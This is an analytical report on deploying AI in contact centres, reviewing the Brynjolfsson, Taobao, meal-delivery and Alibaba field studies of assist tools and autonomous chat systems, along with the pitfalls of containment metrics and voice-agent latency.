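Airbnb's engineers built their guidance system in only a day or two, but they already had a large, well-kept collection of articles to build on. Preparing such a collection is probably much of the work of adopting AI in a contact centre. Most help articles are written for readers who can ask a colleague, and they can leave out exceptions that everyone in the team knows. When Bako and colleagues examined the cases where their system couldn't supply enough evidence, they found that the cause was text missing from the articles, not the search or the model.

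T-Tech had the same difficulty. Its articles on the referral programme grew by more than a third during the project, from about 34,000 tokens to 47,000, and after that expansion a quarter of claims lacked full support. Longer articles could not have closed the whole gap, because many of the missing facts were in customer records. Some of those records were open only to staff, and the company had to adapt older software before the model could use others securely.

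Gupta and colleagues advise firms to build the connections to customer data and the functions that act on accounts before writing any prompts. Nubank added such connections in stages to its system for questions about undelivered cards. The first version could only search articles and transfer customers to a person. Later versions gained a written procedure, access to delivery tracking, and finally the ability to order a new card. The best version raised the share of customers served without a representative by 29 percentage points. Many firms' chatbots resemble the first version, in that they can explain the refund policy but can't look up a customer's purchase.

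Permissions are a separate obstacle. A firm has to decide who may see an account, how large a refund the software may issue, and who is responsible for mistakes. T-Tech avoided part of the problem by giving its referral system seven functions that read information and none that change anything, so requests that need an action go to a person. Nubank keeps decisions about credit and debt inside its existing regulated processes and logs every function call. It tries each new version on 1% of conversations first, and tested ten versions of the card system against its older software. These precautions are sensible, but together they slow adoption.

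Assist tools need less of this groundwork because the representative already has permission to issue refunds and can look up information the model can't access. This may be one reason the software company could introduce its tool in 2020, when language models were much weaker.

### What changes on the phone

Most AI phone systems use one of two designs. A cascade uses one model to transcribe the caller, a language model to write the reply, and a third model to speak it. A speech-to-speech system uses a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. Cascades are easier to inspect and change, because a firm can read the transcript that the language model received and replace one part at a time. Speech-to-speech models can answer faster and keep information about tone of voice.

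Delays in a cascade add up. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports typical waits of 0.4 seconds for the transcript, a little under half a second for the language model to begin its answer, and 0.2 seconds for the speech to begin, about one second in all. Callers can wait much longer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems for Freight Technologies, a company that negotiates prices with hauliers. The typical wait between the end of the caller's sentence and a proper answer was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, while the most common gap in human conversation is under 0.2 seconds.

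Each function call the software made added about a second to the caller's wait. *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that every voice system it tested slowed down in the same way. The jacket refund needs at least three lookups and a payment, so a phone version would have to run some of these steps at the same time or fill the silence with something like "let me check that for you".

Transcription errors matter most in numbers and names. In the Freight Technologies test, the two cascades got about 5% to 6% of words wrong but about 13% of amounts. The third system, OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Live, got 2.9% of amounts wrong. Every system was tested on the same clear recordings of one speaker, so real calls would probably produce more errors. "Sixty" and "sixteen" sound alike on a bad line, and a misheard surname can make a genuine customer fail the identity check. Asking callers to spell their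 names helps if the system puts the letters together correctly.

People say "ok" or "uh-huh" to show that they are listening, and software can mistake this for an answer. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played an "ok" while the system was still speaking, one cascade recorded an agreement on the price in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15, while GPT-Live never did. In a refund call, a system could take such an "ok" as consent to $60.

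Accents affect some systems far more than others. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested systems released between December 2025 and February 2026. xAI's system performed 38% worse with a range of accents than with clear American speech, while Google's performed almost as well. Voice systems have improved a lot since, but a contact centre that serves many countries should test with its own callers' voices, because a system can perform well on average and still often misunderstand one group of customers.

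### Uses that customers don't see

After a call or chat, a representative usually writes a note for whoever deals with the customer next. A language model can draft this note from the transcript, and the representative corrects it. When software hands a customer over to a representative, a good summary also saves the customer from explaining the problem again.

A model can also record why each customer got in touch. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Cisco, the American technology company, that does this for each call. Contact centres can use the results to classify new calls, spot trends and write answers to common questions. If forty people complain about a $60 refund offer in one morning, the offer is probably badly worded, and rewriting it would help more than answering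 the complaints faster.

Managers also use models to score conversations for quality. A supervisor can listen to only a small sample of calls, while software can check every transcript against a fixed set of questions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives examples such as "Did the agent avoid assisting the customer?" One of its criteria counts the customer's experience as good unless the customer shows dissatisfaction or rejects the outcome, so a conversation would meet it even if the customer gave up without complaining.

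Such scores need checking against human judgement. At Nubank, three specialists labelled conversations so that the bank could test the models that score its autonomous systems. On one question, a model with hand-written instructions agreed with the specialists 69% of the time, less than the 78% it would have achieved by always giving the more common answer. After the bank used software to rewrite the instructions, agreement rose to 89%. On another question, the improved version reached only 73%. That may be good enough to compare two versions of a system over thousands of chats, but it is a poor basis for deciding one representative's bonus.

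The simulated customers in Ray and colleagues' benchmark tests have different accents, call from noisy places, interrupt, cough, and turn away to speak to someone else. A contact centre could use similar software to let new representatives practise handling angry customers, which may help the representatives become faster and calmer.

Finally, models can help keep the articles up to date. T-Tech's checking software lists the claims in human replies that it can't verify. Editors and developers then use the list to revise the articles, give the model access to more records and clarify the rules for its replies. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (Pachtrachai, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amity Solutions, a company in Bangkok, builds a searchable collection of knowledge from selected call transcripts. The selection matters because transcripts contain representatives' mistakes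 as well as their knowledge.

### How firms count success

A contact is "contained" if the software finishes it without passing it to a person, and "resolved" if the customer's problem is solved. Firms often treat the two as the same. Meyer and colleagues define containment as the share of calls that software resolves without a handover, and Nubank's self-service rate also combines the two. But firms can easily count only the handovers, because these are logged and a solved problem may leave no record.

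Customers who give up create a large gap between the sessions counted as automated and the problems solved. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) notes that people can leave a contact centre's queue silently, and anyone in a text chat can stop typing. T-Tech's action-predicting system counts a session as automated if the system is waiting for a reply and the customer doesn't send one in time. If she writes again later, that counts as a new session.

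Take 100 refund chats, of which the software passes 20 to representatives and contains 80. Of those 80 customers, 50 have their problem solved, 8 come back by chat a few days later, 12 phone instead, and 10 give up and lose their money. Here are four ways to count the same work:

| Measure | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No handover to a person | 80 |
| No handover and no repeat chat | 72 |
| No handover and no repeat chat or call | 60 |
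| Problem solved by the software | 50 |

Failures can even raise the containment rate. If the eight customers who return by chat get the same useless answer and leave again, the log shows 88 contained chats out of 108, and the rate rises from 80% to 81.5%. The measures also miss mistakes in the customer's favour, because someone who receives $80 instead of $60 has no reason to come back and her chat counts as a success.

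A firm can guard against counting customers who gave up as successes by tracking several measures at once. When T-Tech compared its referral system with its older scripted bot, the share of conversations closed without a human agent rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Stoianov and colleagues note that a closed conversation may not have solved the customer's problem, so they also counted repeat contacts within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Human reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new system's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. These results make it unlikely that the gain came mainly from customers giving up.

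The right period for counting repeat contacts depends on the problem. Forty-eight hours may be enough for a question about the rules of a referral programme, but a refund can take a week to reach a bank account, so a customer whose refund failed wouldn't know within 48 hours. Taobao's researchers have used both three and seven days. Ratings don't solve this problem either, because firms can influence them by choosing which cases the system handles. Gupta and colleagues note that a firm can raise its ratings by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people, though this lowers its self-service rate. A firm could also raise containment by making representatives hard to reach.

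Completion rates also depend on which chats are counted. In Alibaba's August 2024 trial, its autonomous system finished 35% of the chats it handled without human help, according to Wang and colleagues. But fewer than one chat in ten was eligible for the system, so at that rate it would have finished fewer than 4% of all chats on its own.

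## What happens when AI advises human representatives

An assist tool improves service only if representatives use its suggestions and those suggestions are better than what they would have written themselves. Researchers have measured the effect on real contacts at three firms: the American software company, an American meal delivery company and Taobao. At the software company, representatives with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. At Taobao, where representatives used the tool in about a quarter of chats, it shortened an eight-minute chat by about five seconds. Most of the difference between these results probably comes from the kind of enquiry.

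### A gradual rollout at a software company

The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied introduced its assist tool in stages. About 50 representatives piloted it in August 2020. In an average team, 5% of the people at work had it in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. The study covers 3 million chats and 5,172 representatives. The 1,636 representatives with the tool handled 1.2 million of the chats.

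Scheduling largely decided who got the tool and when. Everyone first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two employees of the tool's supplier could run them. Managers spread each team across several sessions so enough people stayed available to customers. The company also bought a limited number of licences, so many representatives never got the tool during the study.

Comparing representatives who had the tool with those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group already resolved 2.0 issues per hour before getting it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Comparing the same people before and after they got it would also be misleading, because representatives speed up with experience and the enquiries change with the tax season.

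Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups. Suppose Ana gets the tool in November and Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.5 issues per hour, and Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ben's gain of 0.2 is an estimate of what would have happened to Ana anyway, so the tool gets credit for the other 0.3. A regression makes this comparison for all representatives and months at once:

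issues per hour = representative's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + β × tool + chance

Here "tool" is 1 in the months when a representative has access and 0 otherwise, so β is the gain from access. Adjusting only for month and office gave a β of 0.47 issues per hour, or 24% of the earlier average of 1.97. Also adjusting for each representative's usual level and time in the job reduced β to 0.30, or 15%. About a third of the first estimate therefore reflected who got the tool and how experienced they were.

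The method would still overstate the tool's effect if managers gave it first to people who were about to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by using the date when each representative's team first got access, which a manager could less easily tailor to one person. The estimated gain was larger, at 0.55 issues per hour. They also looked at the pilot, in which the company chose the recipients at random. They could identify 22 recipients but couldn't identify the control group, so they compared the 22 with all colleagues who didn't yet have the tool and found a gain similar to the main study's. Neither check is perfect, but together they make it unlikely that managers' choices explain the whole gain.

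Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond circulated an earlier version of the study in 2023, which put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. Articles still quote these figures, but the later version replaces them.

### Where the 15% came from

Before they had the tool, representatives handled 2.4 chats per hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97 issues per hour.

| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with access |
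|---|---|---|
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.1, effectively no change |

Nearly all of the gain came from handling more chats. Chats per hour rose by 15%. Handle time fell by 8.5%, which allows about 9% more chats per hour, and the rest of the increase came from representatives handling more chats at once. The averages imply that a representative had about 1.7 chats open at once before the tool and 1.8 afterwards.

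Customers were about as likely as before to get their problem solved and to recommend the representative, so the extra speed did not visibly reduce quality on average. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed, though, because the company's three main measures did not include repeat contacts and some of its subcontractors didn't record resolution consistently.

### Beginners gained most

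Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked representatives by an index of speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the AI tool. With the tool, the lowest-ranked fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the highest-ranked fifth showed no gain. Representatives in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year's service showed no gain. Each analysis adjusted for the other factor, so skill and experience both matter. The gain for less skilled and less experienced workers was about 30%.

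New representatives initially resolved about 1.8 issues per hour. Those without the AI tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 per hour, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 per hour after five months. People who got the tool in their fifth month then began to improve faster. Representatives with two months' service and the tool did at least as well as colleagues with more than six months' service and no tool.

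The turnover explanation for adoption relies on this shorter ramp-up. A shorter ramp-up alone would give a centre with 40% turnover about 3% more capacity. The gain is much larger than that because assisted beginners surpassed the level that unassisted colleagues reached after eight months or more.

Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts for the best and most experienced representatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice distracted them, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one.

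When a study groups people by past performance, the results can be partly due to luck. Representatives who had an unusually good or bad month by chance tend to move back towards their average in the next one, with or without a new tool. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for it by plotting the productivity of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time. All three rose after the tool arrived, and the top third did not show the fall towards the others that regression to the mean would predict.

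### What representatives learned

Beginners who got faster with the tool might just be copying its suggestions. If so, they should slow down again when the suggestions stop, and the tool's occasional failures made it possible to check this. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer at the supplier ran a test that crashed the system. The tool normally makes no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

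When the tool was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before representatives had it. When it failed and showed no suggestions, representatives were hardly faster than before if they had received the tool a month earlier, but clearly faster after three months. This improvement during failures came from representatives who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster. Representatives seem to have learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

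This evidence is less solid than the main result. The tool rarely failed, and its failures did not happen at random. The estimated time saving was 15% to 25% during failures, which is larger than when the tool worked. This makes little sense unless the chats during failures also differed in some way. The records of individual chats cover only their length, so they can't show whether representatives had become better at solving problems.

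Representatives may have learned more from the tool than from the firm's existing coaching because it commented on far more conversations. Managers met each representative once a week and could review only a few chats. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, busy managers often point to a weak number, such as a long handle time, without explaining what to do differently. The tool suggested specific sentences during the conversation.

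Representatives followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The 20% of representatives who followed the fewest in their first month still became about 10% more productive, while the 20% who followed the most became close to 25% more productive. Some of that difference may be due to who chose to follow the suggestions, since representatives who expected to benefit had more reason to do so. But those who were sceptical at first followed more suggestions over time, as one would expect if they found them useful.

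The tool helped most with fairly rare problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to sort the chats by topic, and half were about either payroll and taxes or account access.

| Topics, by how common they are | Fall in chat length |
|---|---|
| The two most common topics (half of all chats) | About 10% |
| Fairly rare topics (between the most common 75% and 90% of chats) | 14% |
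| The rarest topics (the last 10% of chats) | 11% |

Even a new representative knows how to reset a password, so a suggestion adds little. For the rarest questions, such as those about international tax treaties, the model had few examples to learn from. Suggestions can add more on questions in between, where the model had seen many cases and the representative only a few. A representative's own experience with a topic also mattered. Among topics equally common across the company, the tool shortened chats by 15% on those the representative had met least often and by 10% on those met most often. A firm that offers suggestions only for its most frequent questions, perhaps because these are easiest to check, may therefore be using the tool where it helps least.

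Representatives' English improved too. About 80% of them worked in the Philippines, where English is an official language but some local expressions sound odd to Americans. Gemini rated their writing from one to five for clarity and for similarity to a native speaker's. Most scored between 4.3 and 4.7 before they had the tool. Scores then rose for everyone, but more in the Philippines than in the United States.

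Weaker representatives also began to write more like stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. This rise is larger than it looks, because one person's own chats from different months score only about 0.67. It is consistent with the tool passing on top performers' habits, although a change in what customers asked about could have had a similar effect.

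### Politer customers and fewer departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was 0.14 before representatives had the AI tool and rose by 0.18, a large change of about half a standard deviation. The tone of the representatives' own messages barely moved, because it was already almost uniformly positive. Customers had asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and that rate fell by almost a quarter.

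Customers may have been more polite because they got useful answers sooner, or because the supplier had trained the model to prefer replies that express empathy. Either way, the job became less unpleasant for representatives, who often take the blame for things they can't control.

Among representatives with less than six months' service, attrition was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, a 40% reduction from the baseline of 25%. In a centre with high turnover, this would be a second way for an assist tool to pay for itself, beyond making beginners more productive.

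The attrition figure is weaker evidence than the productivity figure. A person leaves a job only once, so the researchers could not compare the same representative with and without the tool. They instead compared representatives with the same length of service. If managers gave the scarce licences to people they expected to stay, the figure would overstate the tool's effect on attrition.

### A randomised test on refund chats

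Ni and colleagues' study at Taobao had a cleaner design because Alibaba assigned its tool at random. The trial involved 5,940 representatives who had less than a year's service, averaging four months. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, 2,895 of them had the tool and 3,045 did not. The data cover 2.56 million chats that the representatives handled during the trial and the four weeks before it.

The results include the effect of having the tool, whether or not the representative used it, and an estimate of the effect of using it.

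| Outcome | Typical value | Effect of having the tool | Effect of using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from one to five | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were one or two | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | None | None |

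Having the tool saved representatives about three seconds in identifying the issue and five seconds over the whole chat, but they handled no more chats per day than those without it.

### Having the tool and using it

Representatives in the trial could ignore the suggestions, and mostly did. Comparing the chats in which they used a suggestion with the others would be misleading, because weaker representatives used the tool more and everyone used it less when busy. Random assignment avoids this problem. The groups with and without the tool started out alike, so any later difference between them must come from the tool. If the tool has no effect on chats in which representatives ignore it, the whole difference comes from the chats in which they use it.

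The effect of using the tool is therefore the effect of having access to it divided by the share of use that access produced. For customer ratings, this share was 0.228 on an average working day, so an access effect of 0.042 implies a use effect of 0.184. This calculation assumes that access affects outcomes only through use. Ni and colleagues tested that assumption on representatives who had the tool but never used it, and found no detectable change in their speed, ratings or repeat contacts.

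The effect of access is the more useful figure for a manager deciding whether to buy a tool, because it is what the firm gets if its staff behave as Taobao's did. The effect of use indicates what the firm might gain if more of them took up suggestions. It does not show what would happen if everyone had to use the tool in every chat, because Taobao's representatives chose when to use it, and they used it slightly more often when its diagnosis matched their own.

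Ratings improved but repeat contacts did not fall. With the tool, representatives could recognise problems sooner and explain outcomes better, but it did not change what they could do for a customer. Alibaba's procedures still determined who got a refund, and a customer who wasn't entitled to one might well contact the company again.

Representatives who used the tool also replied 5.5% faster over the whole chat and sent more messages per message received. Customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often gave replies such as "okay". They may have had less to explain, and they may also have accepted a diagnosis that sounded confident. The rate of repeat contacts did not change, which gives no reason to think the shorter explanations led to better solutions.

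The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the tool to all its representatives. This removed the control group, so the trial can't show whether the effects grew as people learned, which is what happened at the software company.

### Why the best-rated representatives did worse

Ni and colleagues divided the representatives into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows the ratings of representatives who had the tool.

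| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Share of chats in which they used the tool | Rating before the trial | Rating during the trial | Estimated effect of having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Third | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02, not significant |
| Highest | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

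The highest fifth also had 0.9 percentage points more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to divided attention. Taobao's representatives handle two or three chats at once, and when a ready-made suggestion gets one chat under way, a capable representative may move on to another customer and come back late. The estimates are consistent with this. For the highest fifth, using the tool increased the time spent in other chats by 27% and slowed replies by 9%. The delays came in the later stages of a chat, after the suggestions had helped start it. More customers also came back within ten minutes, possibly because the representative had left something unfinished.

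Ni and colleagues found little support for other explanations. The best-rated representatives handled much the same mix of issues as the others, and the tool's diagnoses were about as accurate for both groups. The best-rated representatives relied on the tool less than weaker colleagues did, took no longer to decide whether to accept a suggestion, and had no more chats open than similar representatives without the tool.

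Regression to the mean is a more serious problem here than at the software company. Customers rate only about 15% of chats, so a four-week average can be high or low partly by luck. Even without the tool, the lowest fifth of representatives would probably have improved and the highest fifth got worse. A fair test compares each fifth with the same fifth of the control group, which should have had the same luck. Ni and colleagues' regression model adjusts for each representative and each day, but it appears to subtract one common trend from all five groups.

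Among representatives with the tool, the lowest fifth's rating rose by 0.80, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. The estimate would have been clearly smaller if the lowest fifth of the control group had also recovered, because their gain would have been subtracted. The estimated effect of using the tool is even harder to believe. It is 2.1 points for the lowest fifth, which would raise their ratings from about 2.2 to 4.3 whenever they used the tool, above the best fifth's average. Two lines of suggested text are unlikely to produce a gain that large.

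Some of the pattern may still be real. At the software company, the weakest representatives also gained most and the best lost a little quality, and a check for regression to the mean found no sign of it. But the gains and losses at Taobao are probably exaggerated, and the evidence on divided attention has the same weakness because it uses the same fifths. The average effects are unaffected because they compare whole groups that Alibaba chose at random.

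Alibaba's staff survey, which 834 representatives answered five months later, supports a milder version of this account. About 62% of top-ranked respondents said the suggestions helped them, compared with 71% of low-ranked respondents. Many top-ranked respondents who left comments worried about accuracy. But the survey is a poor guide to when representatives use the tool. Two-thirds said they tended to follow its suggestions at peak times, but in the trial representatives used it less when they had more chats open.

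### Suggested replies at a meal delivery company

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School ran a randomised experiment, published in 2026, at an American company that delivers prepared meals. They tested a tool that predated ChatGPT. Its supplier had trained it on more than 3 million customer service conversations, and it suggested replies that offered help, apologised, acknowledged the customer's feelings or thanked them. The company gave it to its chat representatives on randomly chosen dates, starting on 18 January 2021, until all of them had it.

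*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the experiment covered 138 representatives and more than 250,000 conversations. Representatives with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages were more informative, offered more solutions and improved most in empathy.

The summary also reports that a brand-new representative would reply about 70% faster. This is a projection for a hypothetical person, so it deserves less weight than the average. The study's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* include a simpler comparison that splits the representatives at 190 days of service. The effect on reply time was about a third larger for the newer half. Customers' mood improved for the newer half, while the improvement for the longer-serving half was too small to distinguish from chance. Beginners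 gained more in this study too, but by a smaller margin than the 70% projection suggests.

The tool's effect depended on why customers made contact. When they wanted to cancel a subscription, it helped representatives find out why and offer alternatives, and the customers' mood improved noticeably. When customers complained again about the same problem, representatives replied faster, but the customers were hardly any happier because a kinder message could not fix their repeated delivery problems. As at Taobao, the tool improved how representatives communicated more than how well they solved the problem.

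Quick replies sometimes backfired. Many customers reached a representative only after a chatbot had failed to understand them. If the representative then replied very quickly, some customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and slower replies improved their mood. Representatives seem to have sensed this risk, because they used fewer of the AI's suggestions after a chatbot failure. Another possible explanation, given in the web appendices, is that seeing the chatbot fail made representatives trust the assist tool less. A firm that uses both tools should therefore measure them together, since a bad chatbot can reduce the benefit of a good assist tool.

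*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) analysed a daily survey of how representatives felt at the same kind of company, with the same supplier and the same starting date. Representatives who worked only on chat felt better once they had the tool, especially those who were new or had performed poorly. Those who also answered phone calls or emails, where the tool was not available, felt worse on the days they did that work. Zhang and Narayandas think these representatives had got used to the help and missed it. The tool also made "very happy" answers less common. In interviews, representatives said that solving a customer's problem was rewarding, and accepting suggestions may make it less so.

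### What another firm should expect

Handle time allows the fairest comparison between the software company and Taobao. Access to the tool cut handle time by 8.5% at the software company and 1.1% at Taobao. Staff experience can't explain Taobao's smaller effect, because everyone in its trial was fairly new, which should have favoured the tool. Lower use explains only a little of the gap. The Taobao trial's estimates imply that handle time would have fallen by about 1.6% if representatives had used the tool in 38% of chats, which is roughly how often the software company's representatives followed suggestions.

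The structure of the chats explains more of the difference between the two companies. At the software company, representatives spent much of a 40-minute chat finding out what was wrong, and a good suggestion could save several minutes. At Taobao, identifying the issue took 36 of 466 seconds, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Customers' pauses before replying added up to 261 seconds, more than half the chat, and the tool had no measurable effect on them. Taobao's representatives could also already search a library of set replies, so the tool had less to add.

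A firm can estimate how much it would gain from a tool before buying one by measuring how much time its representatives spend working out the problem or looking for the answer, as opposed to waiting for the customer or another department. Technical support for complicated products is likely to see gains closer to the software company's, while a shop that mostly handles refunds is likely to see gains closer to Taobao's.

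All three tools are old by current standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can look up a customer's records, so their suggestions should be more accurate, and representatives may accept more of them. The suggestions may also help experienced staff, who gained little in 2020 and 2021. But a better model can't make customers reply faster or change the refund policy, so Taobao's result is a useful warning even for a firm with a much better tool.

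If newer models also take over more of the routine questions, the contacts left for representatives will be more like the software company's chats. Assistance might then save more time per contact, but on fewer contacts. In the rarest cases, the model may again have too little information to help.

A better tool may also widen the gap between its potential benefit and the benefit the firm actually gets. Representatives at the software company ignored about six in ten suggestions. Some of those suggestions were wrong or irrelevant, so a firm that simply demands higher use could lower quality. Representatives need to judge when the tool is right, which is harder than using it more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

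Three firms are also a small and probably favourable sample, because firms with successful tools have more reason to let researchers publish. The software study relied on the tool's supplier for access, and two of the Alibaba study's six authors work for Alibaba. These ties do not invalidate the results, and the Alibaba study reports disappointing ones. Still, the average contact centre that buys an assist tool will probably gain less than 15%.

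The software company's product was also fairly stable. Where products change quickly, a model trained on past conversations may suggest outdated answers, and the gains could be smaller or negative.

The effect of higher productivity on the workforce is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could answer the same number of customers with 12% fewer hours of work. But if customer service improved, some people who now avoid it because of the long waits might get in touch, which would create more work.

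### The best workers teach the model and gain least

The software company's tool learned from its best representatives' chats, but those representatives got almost no benefit from it, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Their bonuses did not account for how their chats helped hundreds of colleagues improve.

Top representatives could lose money because of the tool. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that many representatives had probably earned larger bonuses thanks to it, but that firms commonly raise their targets when too many people reach them. Suppose a bonus starts at 2.5 issues per hour, and a top representative resolves 2.7 with or without the tool. If the model uses what it learned from her to help beginners reach 2.5, and the firm then raises the target to 2.9, she loses her bonus although her work has not changed.

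This also gives the best representatives less reason to keep producing good examples. At the software company, their use of suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though the suggestions helped them little. If they send the model's replies instead of writing their own, the next version is trained on the earlier version's output. Its training data will then contain fewer new solutions, which matters most when a product changes and nobody has yet worked out the best answer.

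Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this decline during their study. Representatives who got the tool later, and so used a newer version of the model, gained as much in their first month as those who got it earlier. But the rollout lasted only months, and a decline could take much longer to appear. The risk is smaller for tools that rely mainly on written procedures, although somebody still has to notice when a procedure no longer works.

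Paying representatives for time spent teaching the model is simpler than paying them for each useful example, because it is hard to tell which conversations improved the model. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask skilled representatives to review the tool's suggestions and write better ones. Firms could also let their best representatives work without suggestions. This would slow these representatives only slightly, since the tool hardly makes them faster, and firms would keep a supply of answers that people worked out themselves.

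## What happens when AI answers customers itself

The best evidence on how customers react to an autonomous system comes from Taobao, where Alibaba compared such a system with human representatives in August 2024. The system finished chats faster, and customers came back about as often but rated the service clearly lower.

### Alibaba's randomised experiment

The trial involved 647 representatives, and Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 of their chats from that month. Alibaba used employee numbers to divide the representatives at random. For the first two weeks everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 representatives supervised the autonomous system in the chats it could take on and answered the rest themselves. The other 345 answered every chat themselves.

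Alibaba labelled chats as suitable or unsuitable for AI in both groups, and 39,432 of them, or 5.8%, were suitable. The researchers could therefore compare suitable chats that the system answered first with suitable chats that a person answered throughout. Because Alibaba assigned the representatives at random, every comparison in this table is randomised:

| Outcome | Chats suitable for AI | Other chats | All chats |
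|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points, not significant | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |
| Customer rating, from one to five | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055, not significant |

Duration fell by about 15.5%. The paper reports 16.8% because it treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, which slightly overstates a large fall.

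The fall in ratings is large, about ten times the average rise of 0.042 from Taobao's assist tool. Repeat contacts may also have risen, rather than stayed the same. The estimated rise was 2.3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The system may therefore have resolved slightly fewer problems than people did.

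Ratings dropped for the suitable chats, but there were so few of these that the average across all chats barely moved.

### Four ways a supervised chat ended

In one example of a handover in the paper, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The system apologised, and when the customer sent a screenshot, it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A representative then took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

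Alibaba's monitoring algorithms triggered a handover when a request was beyond the system's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). The supervising representative could also step in before the algorithms did. The system handled all other chats to the end.

Alibaba could not decide at random how a chat would end. Wang and colleagues therefore paired each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar one that a representative in the control group had handled alone. They matched the type of problem, the customer's history, the tone and urgency of the first message, and the representative's earlier performance. This table gives the differences, with durations converted to ordinary percentages:

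| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Early takeover by the representative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

All the time savings came from the 35% of chats that the system finished alone. Every kind of handover made a chat longer than if a person had answered from the start, because the customer had already spent time with the software.

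These matched figures are less reliable than the randomised ones. The paired chats had similar first messages, but nobody can tell which customers in the control group would have lost patience with a machine. Chats that ended in an emotional escalation had by definition gone badly, while many of their matches went well, so the comparison probably exaggerates the damage. It probably also exaggerates the time saved when no human stepped in, since those chats include the easiest ones.

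The average of the matched rating figures, weighted by each outcome's share of chats, is −0.45, close to the randomised −0.41. The same average for duration is a fall of about 9%, well short of the randomised 15.5%, so the table is a better guide to the pattern than to the exact size of the effects.

The low ratings for chats without a handover are the most surprising result, because these should have been the system's best chats and customers came back no more often than after talking to a person. Wang and colleagues think the way the system communicates caused the low ratings. Some customers may also have disliked dealing with software regardless of what it wrote, or given up and left a bad rating.

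### Why upset customers were hard to win back

Representatives reached upset customers late. The paper's averages imply that a customer and the system had exchanged messages about seven times before an emotional escalation, compared with about three times before a technical one and between three and four before an early takeover. By the time an emotional escalation happened, the customer's mood had already worsened. After a technical escalation, the problem was still mostly practical, and a representative could fix it.

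Representatives also seem to have tried less hard with upset customers. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in other handovers, and replied slightly more slowly. A language model scored their messages lower for effort to gather information, quality of solutions and initiative, but the same for empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe their efforts make no difference.

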